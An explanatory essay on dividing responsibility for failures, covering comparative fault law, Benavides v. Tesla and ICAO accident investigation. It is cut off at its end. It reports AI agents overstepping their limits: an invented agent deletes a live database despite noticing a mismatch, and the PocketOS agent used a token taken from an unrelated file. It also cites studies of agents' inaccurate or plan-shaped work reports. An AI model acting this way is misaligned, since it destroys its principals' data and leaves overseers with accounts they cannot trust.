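# Dividing responsibility for failures: comparative fault, contributing factors, blameless postmortems, and how AI systems should account for their own part

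## What is divided when several parties share a failure

Several parties often contribute to a serious failure. A ship's owner, its crew and the harbour may all contribute to one collision, and a database may be lost through the combined faults of an engineer, a hosting company and a piece of software. Courts, accident investigators and engineering teams handle such cases differently, and they disagree about whether to assign anyone a share of the responsibility at all. Some of that disagreement arises because "responsibility" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish four of them. *Hart on Responsibility* lists these as the duties of a role, the causing of an outcome, liability for it, and the capacity to answer for one's conduct.

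### Five questions after a failure

People investigating a failure tend to ask five questions, often all at once: what happened, what made a difference to the outcome, who fell short of a standard, who must pay, and what should change. Answering one does not settle the others.

Causal contribution is the difference a party's act or omission made to whether, or how badly, the failure occurred. It is separate from the sequence of events, which is a matter of record. Lawyers usually start with the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the act. This test works well in many cases but fails when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm. If two hunters independently shoot and kill the same person at the same moment, the test clears both, a result few people accept. Some theorists therefore prefer a test that counts both shots as causes. As the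 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains, an act passes this test if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the harm.

A party is at fault when its conduct falls short of a standard it had to meet, even if that conduct made no difference to the outcome. In an English case from the 1960s, three night watchmen came to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea. The casualty doctor, without examining them, told a nurse by telephone to send them home to their own doctors. About five hours later, one of them died of arsenic poisoning. The judge found that the hospital had fallen below the standard of care but did not hold it liable, because even with proper treatment there was little or no chance that the man would have received the antidote in time.

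A party can also owe compensation without having been careless. In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, in a storm so violent that no prudent master would have left. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing each line as it wore through, and the waves repeatedly threw the hull against the dock, causing $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), a majority of the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the crew had shown good judgment but still made the ship's owner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. If a disabled ship had drifted into the dock, its owner would have owed nothing. Two judges dissented, arguing that a master who took due care was not at fault, that the damage was an inevitable accident, and that a dock owner who rents out moorings takes that risk.

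The majority imposed liability, a legal duty to pay for or otherwise answer for a loss. A party can be liable without having fallen short or caused anything, as when an employer must pay for an employee's wrong. In some cases the law only decides who bears a risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility.

Blame means holding a party's fault against it, by criticism or penalty. A ward sister who decides not to hold a nurse's slip against her has withheld blame, though the slip was still a fault. Accountability is different again: it means having to explain what one did and to help put it right, with or without blame. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) the philosopher Antony Duff illustrates the explaining half with a driver who has run into a parked car. The car's owner should not blame the driver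 straight away, since the steering may have failed despite careful maintenance, or a child may have run into the road. But the owner can expect an explanation, and can fairly criticise a driver who walks off with a shrug. (Swerving to avoid a snail would be an explanation too, just not a good enough one.)

Duff, however, thinks that calling someone to answer for damage already carries a presumption of blame, which a good explanation then lifts. Anyone who wants full explanations without blame has to suspend that presumption, and announcing a no-blame policy may not be enough.

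The last question, what should change, can be answered without finding anyone at fault. The dock owner in Duluth might have wanted better fenders whichever way the court had ruled.

### The deleted-database example

The following incident is invented.

An engineer asks an AI agent, an AI system that can take actions through software tools, to clean up an old test database. The engineer gives it a credential that also opens the live database the business runs on. The agent reaches the live database and notices that its name does not match the request, but deletes it without asking. A confirmation step would have stopped the deletion, but the hosting company's delete command does not have one. The engineer's company turns to its backups and finds that they have been failing unnoticed for nine days. The loss comes to $200,000.

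| Party | Act or omission | If it had gone otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Handed over a credential that also opened the live database | The agent could not have deleted the live database with it |
| AI agent | Noticed the mismatch, did not ask, deleted | The live database would have survived |
| Hosting company | Offered a delete command with no confirmation step | The deletion would have stopped there |
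| Engineer's company | Did not notice nine days of failed backups | The deletion would still have happened, at a lower cost |

All four parties helped cause the failure. The engineer, the agent and the hosting company each pass the but-for test for the deletion, and the engineer's company passes it for the size of the loss. The test does not rank their contributions.

Fault is harder to determine from the facts. The agent's conduct looks worst, at least by the standard a careful human contractor would have to meet, because the agent had the warning and went ahead. A confirmation step would have helped, but whether the hosting company was at fault for not having one depends on whether a contract, law or industry norm required it. The engineer may have been careless with the credential, or may have used the only kind the company issued.

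Liability differs from both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only human beings and bodies with legal personality, such as corporations and states, bear legal responsibility in modern law. So the agent cannot owe any part of the $200,000, however badly it acted. The engineer's company, the hosting company, the agent's developer or some other person must pay, or the victim bears the loss.

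### Witness and participant

A self-report is a party's own account of what it did and how that contributed to a failure. An AI agent's self-report matters because developers rarely follow each step the agent takes, so the report often becomes the "primary account" of what it changed (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*). Web agents are in much the same position. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking such agents' work after the fact, describes a plain-language summary as the most widely used way of conveying an agent's reasoning, and says users can verify the summary only by going back to what the agent did.

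Older research on trust in automation assumed that a designer had built the display or log that the operator reads, but a coding agent's summary comes from the same process whose behaviour it describes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) centres on this point and compares agents' closing reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. A report referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Some omission is reasonable, since a summary that listed every file the agent opened would be useless. But the further the work departed from the agent's stated plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. This is more worrying for anyone investigating a failure, because failures often occur when work has departed from the plan.

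Some reports are also wrong. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports against the underlying records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate tasks to agents, found that inaccurate accounts of the agent's own actions made up 10.3% of reported failures. These figures come mostly from ordinary work, where the typical error is claiming success too early, so they do not measure how well an agent describes a disaster after someone has pointed it out.

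In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database through its hosting provider, Railway. The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why and built his public account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, around its reply, which he presented as "the agent on the record, in writing". The trade press followed with headlines such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

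The agent's reply admitted fault frankly but explained little about the causes. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that it had broken every principle it was given. The text that Crane published does not mention that the agent had taken the access token from a file unrelated to its task. It also omits the missing confirmation step and the backups stored in the same volume as the data, though Crane himself thought Railway's failings were arguably worse than those of the company that made the coding tool. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token carried the widest access available. Narrower ones existed, but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. He added that the command ran immediately with no undo option, whereas the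 same deletion through Railway's dashboard could be reversed within 48 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

In the invented example, the agent noticed the mismatch before it acted, and the engineer may learn of that only from the agent or its logs. The agent is therefore the best witness on this point, but it is also a participant, so its evidence here concerns its own conduct. It is a poor witness on the backups, which it may never have touched.

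### Who did it and who authorised it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acted. Either can fail while the other succeeds. An organisation may know which agent issued a command but be unable to trace the command to a person, for instance because several people share the account the agent used.

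In the deleted-database example, causal attribution is easy because the agent issued the delete command. It is less clear whether the agent had the authority to do so. The engineer's instruction covered only a test database, but the credential they handed over technically permitted the agent to delete the live one. A log at the hosting company would show only a valid credential and a valid command. In the PocketOS case, Railway's system likewise treated the agent's call just as it would have treated one from a routine deployment script.

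Causal attribution gets harder as more agents are involved. Reid and colleagues describe three ways it can fail. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify. There may also be no decisive step because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions, which they call diffuse causation. Better logging helps in the first two cases but not with diffuse causation.

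Suppose a thousand purchasing agents at different firms read the same forecast of a shortage, and each orders an extra month's stock. Each order is sensible, but together they empty the warehouses and cause the shortage. Removing any one order would not prevent it, so no agent is responsible under the but-for test, and none is at fault either. Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm belongs only to the participating agents as a set. That is accurate, but it leaves an injured party with nobody to talk to. They suggest assigning accountability beforehand to named roles, such as a system's owner, so that it does not depend on finding a culprit afterwards.

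Responsibility also becomes harder to divide when agents trigger one another's actions, because it then spreads across owners, users and designers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes this in case studies where agents acted against their owners' interests, for example by destroying files, and leaves open who should answer for it. The deleted database is a simpler failure, with a decisive step and several acts that somebody could reasonably criticise, so it is a fair test for practices developed for human error.

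Three such practices are well established, and each addresses only some of the five questions. Under comparative fault, a court or jury divides responsibility for one loss among the parties by percentage. *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* (Edelman, 2007) describes how these percentages then set how much of the damages each party bears. Air accident investigators list contributing factors, which are the acts, omissions, events and conditions whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, without assigning blame. Software teams write blameless postmortems to find a failure's conditions and remedies without punishing those who took part, sometimes within a "just culture" policy that protects honest error but not recklessness or intended harm.

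## Comparative fault: responsibility in percentages

For most of the nineteenth century, a judge in England or the United States who found both sides careless awarded the injured person either full compensation or, more often, nothing, rather than dividing the loss.

### From all or nothing to shares

The rule, called contributory negligence, goes back to *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809). Forrester had put a pole across part of a road in Derby while repairing his house, and Butterfield, riding fast at dusk, hit it and was hurt. Butterfield lost his claim because a rider taking ordinary care would have seen the pole. American courts adopted the rule in 1824. In its strict form, it defeats the claim of a plaintiff who was even 1% at fault, as the psychologist and lawyer Ashley Votruba explains in *Dividing Responsibility* (2020).

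The courts soon made an exception, which became the doctrine of last clear chance. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), the owner of a donkey had tied its forefeet together and left it on the highway, where a wagon going too fast ran it over. The owner won because the driver could still have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care. The doctrine helped some plaintiffs, but as the legal scholar David Sobelsohn points out in *Comparing Fault* (1985), recovery in any one case was still all or nothing. Butterfield bore his whole loss and the donkey's owner bore none, though both had been careless.

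Judges defended the old rule partly by arguing that nobody could measure shares of fault, as Pennsylvania's highest court did in 1862. Courts dealing with collisions at sea avoided the problem by splitting the loss equally, and American admiralty courts did this until 1975. But an equal split makes a party barely at fault pay as much as a reckless one, and each party's payment shrinks whenever someone adds another party to the lawsuit.

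Congress introduced comparative fault for injured railway workers in 1908. Mississippi adopted it in 1910, Wisconsin in 1931 and England in 1945, followed by 37 American states between 1969 and 1984. According to Votruba, only Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still used contributory negligence as of April 2019.

A proportional rule lets people who were only slightly at fault recover most of their losses. If a driver who was 5% at fault loses $100,000 in a crash, the other driver, who was 95% at fault, pays nothing under the old rule and $95,000 under a proportional one. Percentages also let jurors compensate a slightly careless plaintiff honestly. Under the old rule, they could do so only by finding that the plaintiff had not been careless at all, and critics suspected that some jurors did this. And a jury that divides fault among four parties does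 not have to decide which of them "really" caused the loss, a question that often has no answer.

The economic argument for comparative fault is that a party has a reason to take care if it expects to pay part of every loss it carelessly helps to cause. Contributory negligence put heavy pressure on potential victims, but let a careless defendant off whenever the victim had also been careless. The economist and judge Richard Posner was not persuaded, and described comparative fault as "short-sighted humanitarianism". Edelman, who teaches both mathematics and law, cites work by the economists Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen in which two quite different ways of calculating percentages both give well-informed parties efficient incentives. The economic argument therefore holds even if the percentages are somewhat imprecise, but this also means a jury can't use it to decide which percentage to assign.

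### Thresholds, insolvency and absent parties

Under a pure rule, a plaintiff's own share reduces the award and never cancels it. A plaintiff who was 63% at fault still recovers 37% of the loss. Modified rules add a cut-off, which comes in two main versions. The "forty-nine percent rule" lets plaintiffs recover only if their share is below half, and the "fifty percent rule" also lets them recover at exactly half. Votruba counted twelve states with a pure rule, ten with the first cut-off and 23 with the second. South Dakota goes its own way and asks whether the plaintiff's negligence was slight. (Florida, one of the twelve, has since moved to a modified rule for most negligence claims.)

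In the deleted-database example, suppose a jury assigns 45% of the fault to the engineer's company, 30% to the hosting company and 25% to the agent's developer. The company's 45% covers the backups and the engineer's handling of the credential, since the company is responsible for its employee's actions. The company bears $90,000 of the $200,000 loss and recovers $60,000 from the host and $50,000 from the developer.

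Small changes in the company's share can matter a great deal, depending on the state:

| Company's share | Contributory negligence | Forty-nine percent rule | Fifty percent rule | Pure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | $0 | $110,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 55% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $90,000 |

Raising the company's share of fault from 50% to 55% costs it $10,000 under the pure rule and $100,000 under the fifty percent rule. The table compares the company's share with the two defendants' combined share. Wisconsin compares the plaintiff with each defendant separately, so the company would recover nothing there even at 45%, because its share exceeds both the host's 30% and the developer's 25%.

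All of this assumes that the company can sue for negligence. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, and the service contracts between these firms would probably cap what each could owe.

Now suppose the host is insolvent. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the company collects $50,000 from the developer and bears $150,000 itself. Under the older rule of joint and several liability, a plaintiff can collect the full recoverable amount from any one defendant, so the developer owes $110,000 and has a worthless $60,000 claim against the host. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute from 1977, spreads the missing $60,000 over the remaining parties, including the plaintiff, in proportion to their fault. The developer would pay about $71,400 and the company would bear about $128,600.

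The jury's percentages are the same in all three versions, but the versions differ in who bears the risk that someone cannot pay. States have been moving away from joint and several liability, and this shift puts more of that risk on the injured party.

An absent party causes a similar problem. If the company never sues the host, some states still have the jury assign the host a share of fault. Under several liability, nobody in the case pays that share, so the remaining defendant has an incentive to blame the absent party. If the jury may divide fault only among the parties in court, and keeps the same proportions between them, the company's 45% becomes 64% and the developer's 25% becomes 36%. The company's conduct hasn't changed, but its share is now over the threshold, so it would lose its whole claim under either modified rule.

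The agent's own share would be the hardest to collect, because the agent cannot be liable. If the jury could write "agent: 25%" on the verdict form, then under several liability the company would lose $50,000, and no firm would have a financial reason to make the agent more careful. The court therefore needs a legal ground for assigning the share to a person or a firm. The developer might be at fault for selling an agent that carries on after detecting a mismatch, or for failing to warn customers that it does. Alternatively, a court might treat the agent as the company's tool. The company would then answer for the agent's conduct as it does for the engineer's, and its share would rise from 45% to 70%. It would recover $60,000 under the pure rule and nothing under either modified rule.

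### What juries are told to weigh

Section 8 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability, the American Law Institute's 2000 summary of the law, lists two factors for dividing responsibility. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether the person knew about the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. According to the official comments, this strength depends on how indirect the connection was, the timing of the conduct, and how the risks it created compare with the harm that followed.

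Section 8 assigns no weights to the two factors. Someone who knew about a danger but contributed remotely to the injury could be assigned a larger or smaller share of responsibility than someone who was merely absent-minded but acted last. The drafters preferred to speak of shares of "responsibility" because shares of "causation" would wrongly suggest that people can divide a single injury according to who caused which part.

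The first factor is hard to apply to the deleted-database example. If a human contractor had gone ahead despite the mismatched name, that would count as awareness of the risk. But section 8 is about persons, and the person that would bear the share here is the developer, which noticed nothing that day. The company's lawyers would have to argue about what the developer knew when it released the agent, such as whether its tests had shown agents continuing after similar warnings.

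The forms that jurors fill in add little. Edelman reproduces one that the Supreme Court of Colorado approved. Jurors first answer yes or no to four questions: whether each side was negligent, and whether each side's negligence was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. If all four answers are yes, they treat the combined negligence as 100% and write in a percentage for each side, without recording what they compared. They then state the amount of the damages, ignoring the plaintiff's negligence. The judge reduces that amount by the plaintiff's share or, under Colorado law, dismisses the claim if that share is 50% or more.

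### Two ways to compare

Edelman argues this gap is serious, because two reasonable methods lead to "radically different outcomes". Both start from how far each party fell short of reasonable care. One, which he calls absolute, compares the shortfalls directly. The other, which he calls relative, first divides each shortfall by the care that party owed.

In one of his examples, party A should have taken 100 units of care and took 99, while party B should have taken 200 and took 199. Each fell short by one unit, so the absolute method gives 50% each. But A fell short by 1% and B by only 0.5%, so the relative method gives A two-thirds and B one-third.

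Edelman thinks the better answer depends on how care prevents harm. When one party's care can replace the other's, he models expected damages as 1,000 ÷ (x + y), where x and y are the amounts of care the two parties take. A missing unit of care then adds about 0.011 to expected damages whichever party leaves it out, so an even split is right. When each party's carelessness magnifies the other's, he uses 1,000 ÷ (x × y). A's missing unit then adds 0.0005 and B's adds 0.00025. A has raised expected damages twice as much as B, which matches the relative method.

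The relative method also works when the two kinds of care have no common unit. For example, a landlord spends $900,000 on removing asbestos when a proper job would have cost $1,000,000. The tenant smokes two packs a day, when one is assumed to be reasonable, and develops lung cancer. The landlord fell 10% short. If we measure the tenant's care as the inverse of the number of packs, the tenant fell 50% short. The landlord's share is therefore 10 ÷ (10 + 50), or about 17%, and the tenant's is about 83%.

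This improves on guessing, since jurors can at least say what they compared. Edelman would change the form so that jurors state what percentage of reasonable care each side took and the judge does the calculation. But the method is still arbitrary. If we measure the tenant's negligence by packs over the limit instead of by the inverse, the tenant was 100% over, and the landlord's share drops to about 9%. The choice between the two methods is also less firm than it looks, because taking logarithms of the amounts of care turns the multiplying case into the adding one, as the law professor Daniel Farber pointed out to Edelman.

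The method also requires care to come in degrees, and Edelman accepts that his analysis does not apply where a party either takes care or does not. It therefore does not fit much of the deleted-database example, because the agent either asks before deleting or does not, and a delete command either has a confirmation step or lacks one. Only checking the backups allows for degrees of care, since someone could have done it daily, weekly or never.

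Sobelsohn proposes a different method, which avoids measuring care. He starts from Judge Learned Hand's formula for deciding whether someone was negligent at all. Under that formula, a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the risk it removed, where the risk is the probability of injury times its likely size. Sobelsohn divides the risk by the cost of the precaution for each party and compares the results. In his example, a driver crosses a railway line without slowing down or looking for a train. Slowing down would have cost the driver $15 in lateness and removed a $60 risk, a ratio of 4. The railway had no whistle on its train; one would have cost $20 and removed a $40 risk, a ratio of 2. The ratios add up to 6, so the driver's share is 4 ÷ 6, about 67%, and the railway's is 2 ÷ 6, about 33%.

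Sobelsohn's formula handles yes-or-no precautions well. A confirmation step in the hosting company's delete command would cost little compared with the value of the databases it would save, so the host might bear a large share of the fault. But a ratio ignores scale. Failing to spend $500,000 to remove a $1,000,000 risk scores 2, the same as the missing whistle. The jury would also need probabilities that the parties rarely have. The legal scholar Glanville Williams wrote in 1951 that a judge assessing degrees of negligence was trying to measure "the immeasurable", and should admit that the result was arbitrary. The formula is a good reply to the charge that percentages cannot mean anything, but it does not help much with getting them right in a particular trial.

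### How far jurors agree

Jurors might reach similar figures without any formula if they shared a rough sense of proportion. Votruba tested this by giving 210 American adults, recruited online, the same short account of a crash. Rick is speeding on a wet, foggy road early in the morning. He hits a bus that has run out of fuel and is slightly blocking the road. The participants divided 100% among Rick's driving, the road and weather, the bus, luck and anything else.

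About one in six respondents did not think Rick was negligent, and Votruba left them out of the main analysis. The remaining 165 gave his driving an average of 63%, but answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 27 points. About 26% put Rick below half, 16% at exactly half and 58% above. Four in five chose a multiple of ten, and most of the rest chose a multiple of five. People's general tendency to explain behaviour by personality or by circumstances accounted for only 6% of the variation.

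The two modified rules differ only at exactly 50%, but because of the preference for round numbers, that difference may decide a fair number of cases.

Real jurors deliberate, unlike Votruba's participants, and discussion may narrow or widen their differences. If twelve people with independent views and this much spread simply took the mean, the results would still have a standard deviation of about eight points from one jury to the next. If the typical figure for the engineer's company were 45% and the results followed a normal curve, roughly one jury in four would put it above 50%, and the company would lose $110,000 under either modified rule. One online study of one imaginary crash cannot establish how much verdicts vary in court, but it suggests that a figure of, say, 43% is less precise than it looks.

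Each share also depends on which options are available. Participants gave the weather 15% and the bus 17%, but a court cannot assign a share to fog. If the form listed only Rick and the bus, and their averages stayed in the same proportion, Rick's 63% would become about 79%.

Participants did not apply their own percentages consistently either. Votruba told them that the damage came to $100,000 and that people in some states pay only for their own share. Each extra percentage point of fault should therefore have cost Rick $1,000, but on average it cost him $643. Appeal courts seldom correct a jury's percentages. Minnesota's Supreme Court, for example, leaves the division alone unless no evidence reasonably supports it or it is plainly against the weight of the evidence.

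### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had dropped his phone and was reaching for it, with his foot on the accelerator.

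Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. McGee was not a defendant, as Jonathan Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*. McGee conceded that he had not been driving safely, but testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, monitored drivers' attention better, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury gave Autopilot no share, and the system's behaviour counted only as evidence about Tesla.

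The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reported that the jury valued the parents' suffering at $59 million and Angulo's damages at $70 million. Tesla owes 33% of the combined $129 million, or about $42.6 million. The judgment against Tesla excludes McGee's 67%, about $86.4 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, and Tesla owes all of it. With a third of the responsibility, Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, nearly twice the total compensatory damages.

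The percentage may also affect the punitive damages. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages *after* the reduction for comparative fault, or about $128 million. A cap based on the unreduced damages would be $387 million, too high to reduce the punitive award.

Edelman had warned that jurors might adjust the percentages or the damages to reach a payout they liked. Here the jury gave Angulo $16 million more than his side had requested. It may have done so to offset the driver's large share of the fault, but it could equally have been responding to how badly Angulo was hurt.

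Tesla's main argument was that McGee alone caused the crash, since he was pressing the accelerator and no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. It also said that the verdict would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) calls such verdicts an "innovation tax". This reverses the usual economic argument that shared liability encourages safety, but it is an objection more to holding Tesla liable at all, and to the size of the punitive damages, than to dividing the fault. A one-third share gives a manufacturer some reason to plan for distracted drivers without making it pay for all the harm they cause.

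The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in a ruling made public in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On July 9, 2026, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed its brief the same day, and the appeal was still pending when the Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), was last updated, also on July 9.

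## Contributing factors: how air accident investigators explain without blaming

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided responsibility between Tesla and the driver, and anything Tesla conceded about its car could cost the company money. Air accident investigators award no damages and punish nobody, so they can include causes that no court could hold liable, such as ice crystals in a sensor. They can also report dangers that played no part in the accident. Supporters of this approach add that people talk more freely to an investigator who isn't trying to prove them at fault. The results of confidential reporting schemes help test that claim.

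Supporters also think that singling out a culprit gets the explanation wrong. Staff at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, argued in *Conclusions in Final Reports* (2008) that an accident needs several enabling factors together, each necessary but none sufficient alone. The international federation of pilots' associations, IFALPA, points out in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) that pilots often have to decide quickly on confusing or incomplete information, and that hindsight makes their decisions very easy to judge. An investigator who stops at the pilot's mistake may leave in place the conditions that made it likely.

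### Annex 13 and the final report

The international rules for investigating air accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. ICAO's council first adopted the annex in 1951, and the current text is the thirteenth edition, *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024). Paragraph 3.1 makes preventing accidents and incidents the "sole objective" of an investigation and adds, "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Each country must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator, whose own conduct may have contributed to the accident.

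The country where the accident happened normally investigates. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13 of the Chicago*, the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. These countries also see the draft report, and ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) gives them 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask. The airline and manufacturer can comment through them. The investigators then amend the draft or, if the commenting country prefers, attach the technical points still in dispute.

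A final report has four main parts, which IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) summarises:

- **Factual information** covers the flight, the crew, the weather, the wreckage and the recorders. Where relevant, it also covers the management of the airline, the manufacturer or the regulator.
- **Analysis** works out which of those facts mattered, without adding new ones.
- **Conclusions** list the findings, followed by causes, contributing factors or both.
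- **Safety recommendations** propose what should change.

Findings can include things that were in order, and "The crew held valid licences" is a typical example. Investigators also record the explanations they ruled out. Each conclusion has to keep the degree of certainty it had in the analysis, so the summary can't present a "likely" event as a fact. If the evidence does not show why an aircraft crashed, ICAO wants investigators to say that the causes remain undetermined.

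ICAO asks for the final report within a year if possible. A review of fatal accidents between 1990 and 2016 found that, of the final reports investigators made public, only 25% came out within a year and 84% within three years.

ICAO also advises on wording. Its manual describes one invented landing on a wet runway in two ways, including these two pairs:

| Wording that points at people | Wording that ICAO prefers |
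|---|---|
| Airport management failed to identify and correct poor drainage | The runway had a known and uncorrected lack of drainage |
| The crew mismanaged the aircraft's airspeed | The aircraft crossed the runway threshold 16 knots above its reference speed |

The rewritten line about airspeed is better because it gives a measurement instead of a judgment. The line about drainage improves less, because "known and uncorrected" still implies that somebody knew, and the reader can no longer tell who. ICAO accepts that neutral wording has limits, and tells investigators not to leave out a cause just because readers might infer blame from it.

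### A test of probability

Annex 13 defines causes as actions, omissions, events or conditions, or a combination of them, that "led to" the accident. Contributing factors are the same kinds of thing, but the test is whether their absence "would have reduced the probability" of the accident or made its consequences less severe. Both definitions end with a statement that identifying a cause or factor does not imply fault or liability.

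ICAO's manual used to have a stricter test. In 2008 it still described a cause as something whose removal "would have prevented the occurrence" or reduced the harm. The first half of that is the lawyers' but-for test. The definition of contributing factors, which ICAO added to Annex 13 in 2013, asks for less. A factor F contributes to an accident A if

P(A without F) < P(A with F),

and the left-hand side does not have to be zero.

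Suppose the engineer's company in the deleted-database example let people delete databases without a colleague's approval, and that such approvals catch four mistakes in ten. Requiring approval would have reduced the chance of losing the database from 100% to 60%. The company would probably have lost it anyway, so the missing rule fails the but-for test in a civil court. The missing rule is still a contributing factor, and worth fixing, because it made the loss more likely.

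The wording about combinations also covers the two hunters, whom the but-for test clears. Neither shot is a contributing factor alone, but the two together are, because the victim would have survived if neither hunter had fired. The same reasoning applies to the thousand purchasing agents that together emptied a warehouse.

The definition is weak because it sets no minimum effect. A condition qualifies whether its absence would have cut the chance of an accident from 50% to 49% or from 50% to 1%. Taken literally, the definition would fill reports with trivia, so investigators have to decide what is worth listing. Annex 13 also contains no instruction to weight the factors. According to ICAO's manual, some countries label causes "primary" or "contributing", while others just list them, usually in the order they occurred.

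### Keeping the report out of court

A witness has little reason to trust a no-blame investigation if a claimant's lawyer can read its conclusions to a jury. In 2010, ICAO therefore strengthened its rule separating investigations from proceedings about blame or liability, and added a provision against disclosing the names of the people involved. In 2016, it also gave investigation records more protection. Investigators may publish what the crew said in the cockpit only where the analysis depends on it.

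Under US law, "no part of a report" by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, may serve as evidence in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions (CustomsMobile, *49 USC 1154*). A federal court in Washington State applied this rule in a case involving a helicopter parts company. It struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

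Under eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, the bar on using reports in court applies to the Board's own report, including the probable cause, but courts may admit the factual reports that individual investigators write. A jury can therefore learn what investigators found inside an engine but not what the Board concluded from it. This matters to aircraft owners and pilots because, according to AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, the factual report is often the only evidence of an aircraft's condition if the Board has taken it apart. The firm Alan Armstrong Law describes a separate exception for cockpit recordings, under which a judge who has privately reviewed a transcript may release unpublished parts to a litigant who could not otherwise get a fair trial.

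So a court and the Board can reach different conclusions about the same crash, and AOPA reports that they sometimes do. The statute also covers only civil actions for damages, not criminal trials, where a witness may have the most to lose.

### The dispute over "cause"

In October 2008 ICAO's member countries met in Montréal and debated whether final reports should keep listing "causes". Some proposed deleting the word, others replacing it with "contributing factors", and others using both. ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 1.4* (2008) gives the arguments for and against the word. Lawyers use "cause" in arguing about blame and compensation, so an investigator's list of causes can seem to assign blame. But the public and lawmakers benefit from a clear official explanation of why an aircraft crashed, and if investigators won't give one, somebody less expert or less impartial may. Some countries'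 laws also require a finding of cause.

The delegates also noticed that some of the proposals seemed to be an indirect response to the criminal prosecution of people involved in accidents. Under the compromise they reached, a country may use either term or both, and ICAO agreed to define "contributing factors", which Annex 13 did not yet do.

IFALPA still wants investigators to stop using the word "cause". Its 2023 paper argues that journalists often read only the paragraph headed "causes", and that the public then believes a few easily avoided errors explain the crash. It lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay as countries whose investigators never used the word or have dropped it. IFALPA represents pilots, who have an obvious interest in the change because their actions come last in many accidents and are easy to call the cause. It also offers no evidence that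 a new heading would change what people read, and a hurried reporter could quote the first contributing factor just as easily.

Contrary to what IFALPA wants, the NTSB states a "probable cause", often a single failure, and lists contributing factors beneath it. Its report on an early death involving an automated car shows the effect of this ordering.

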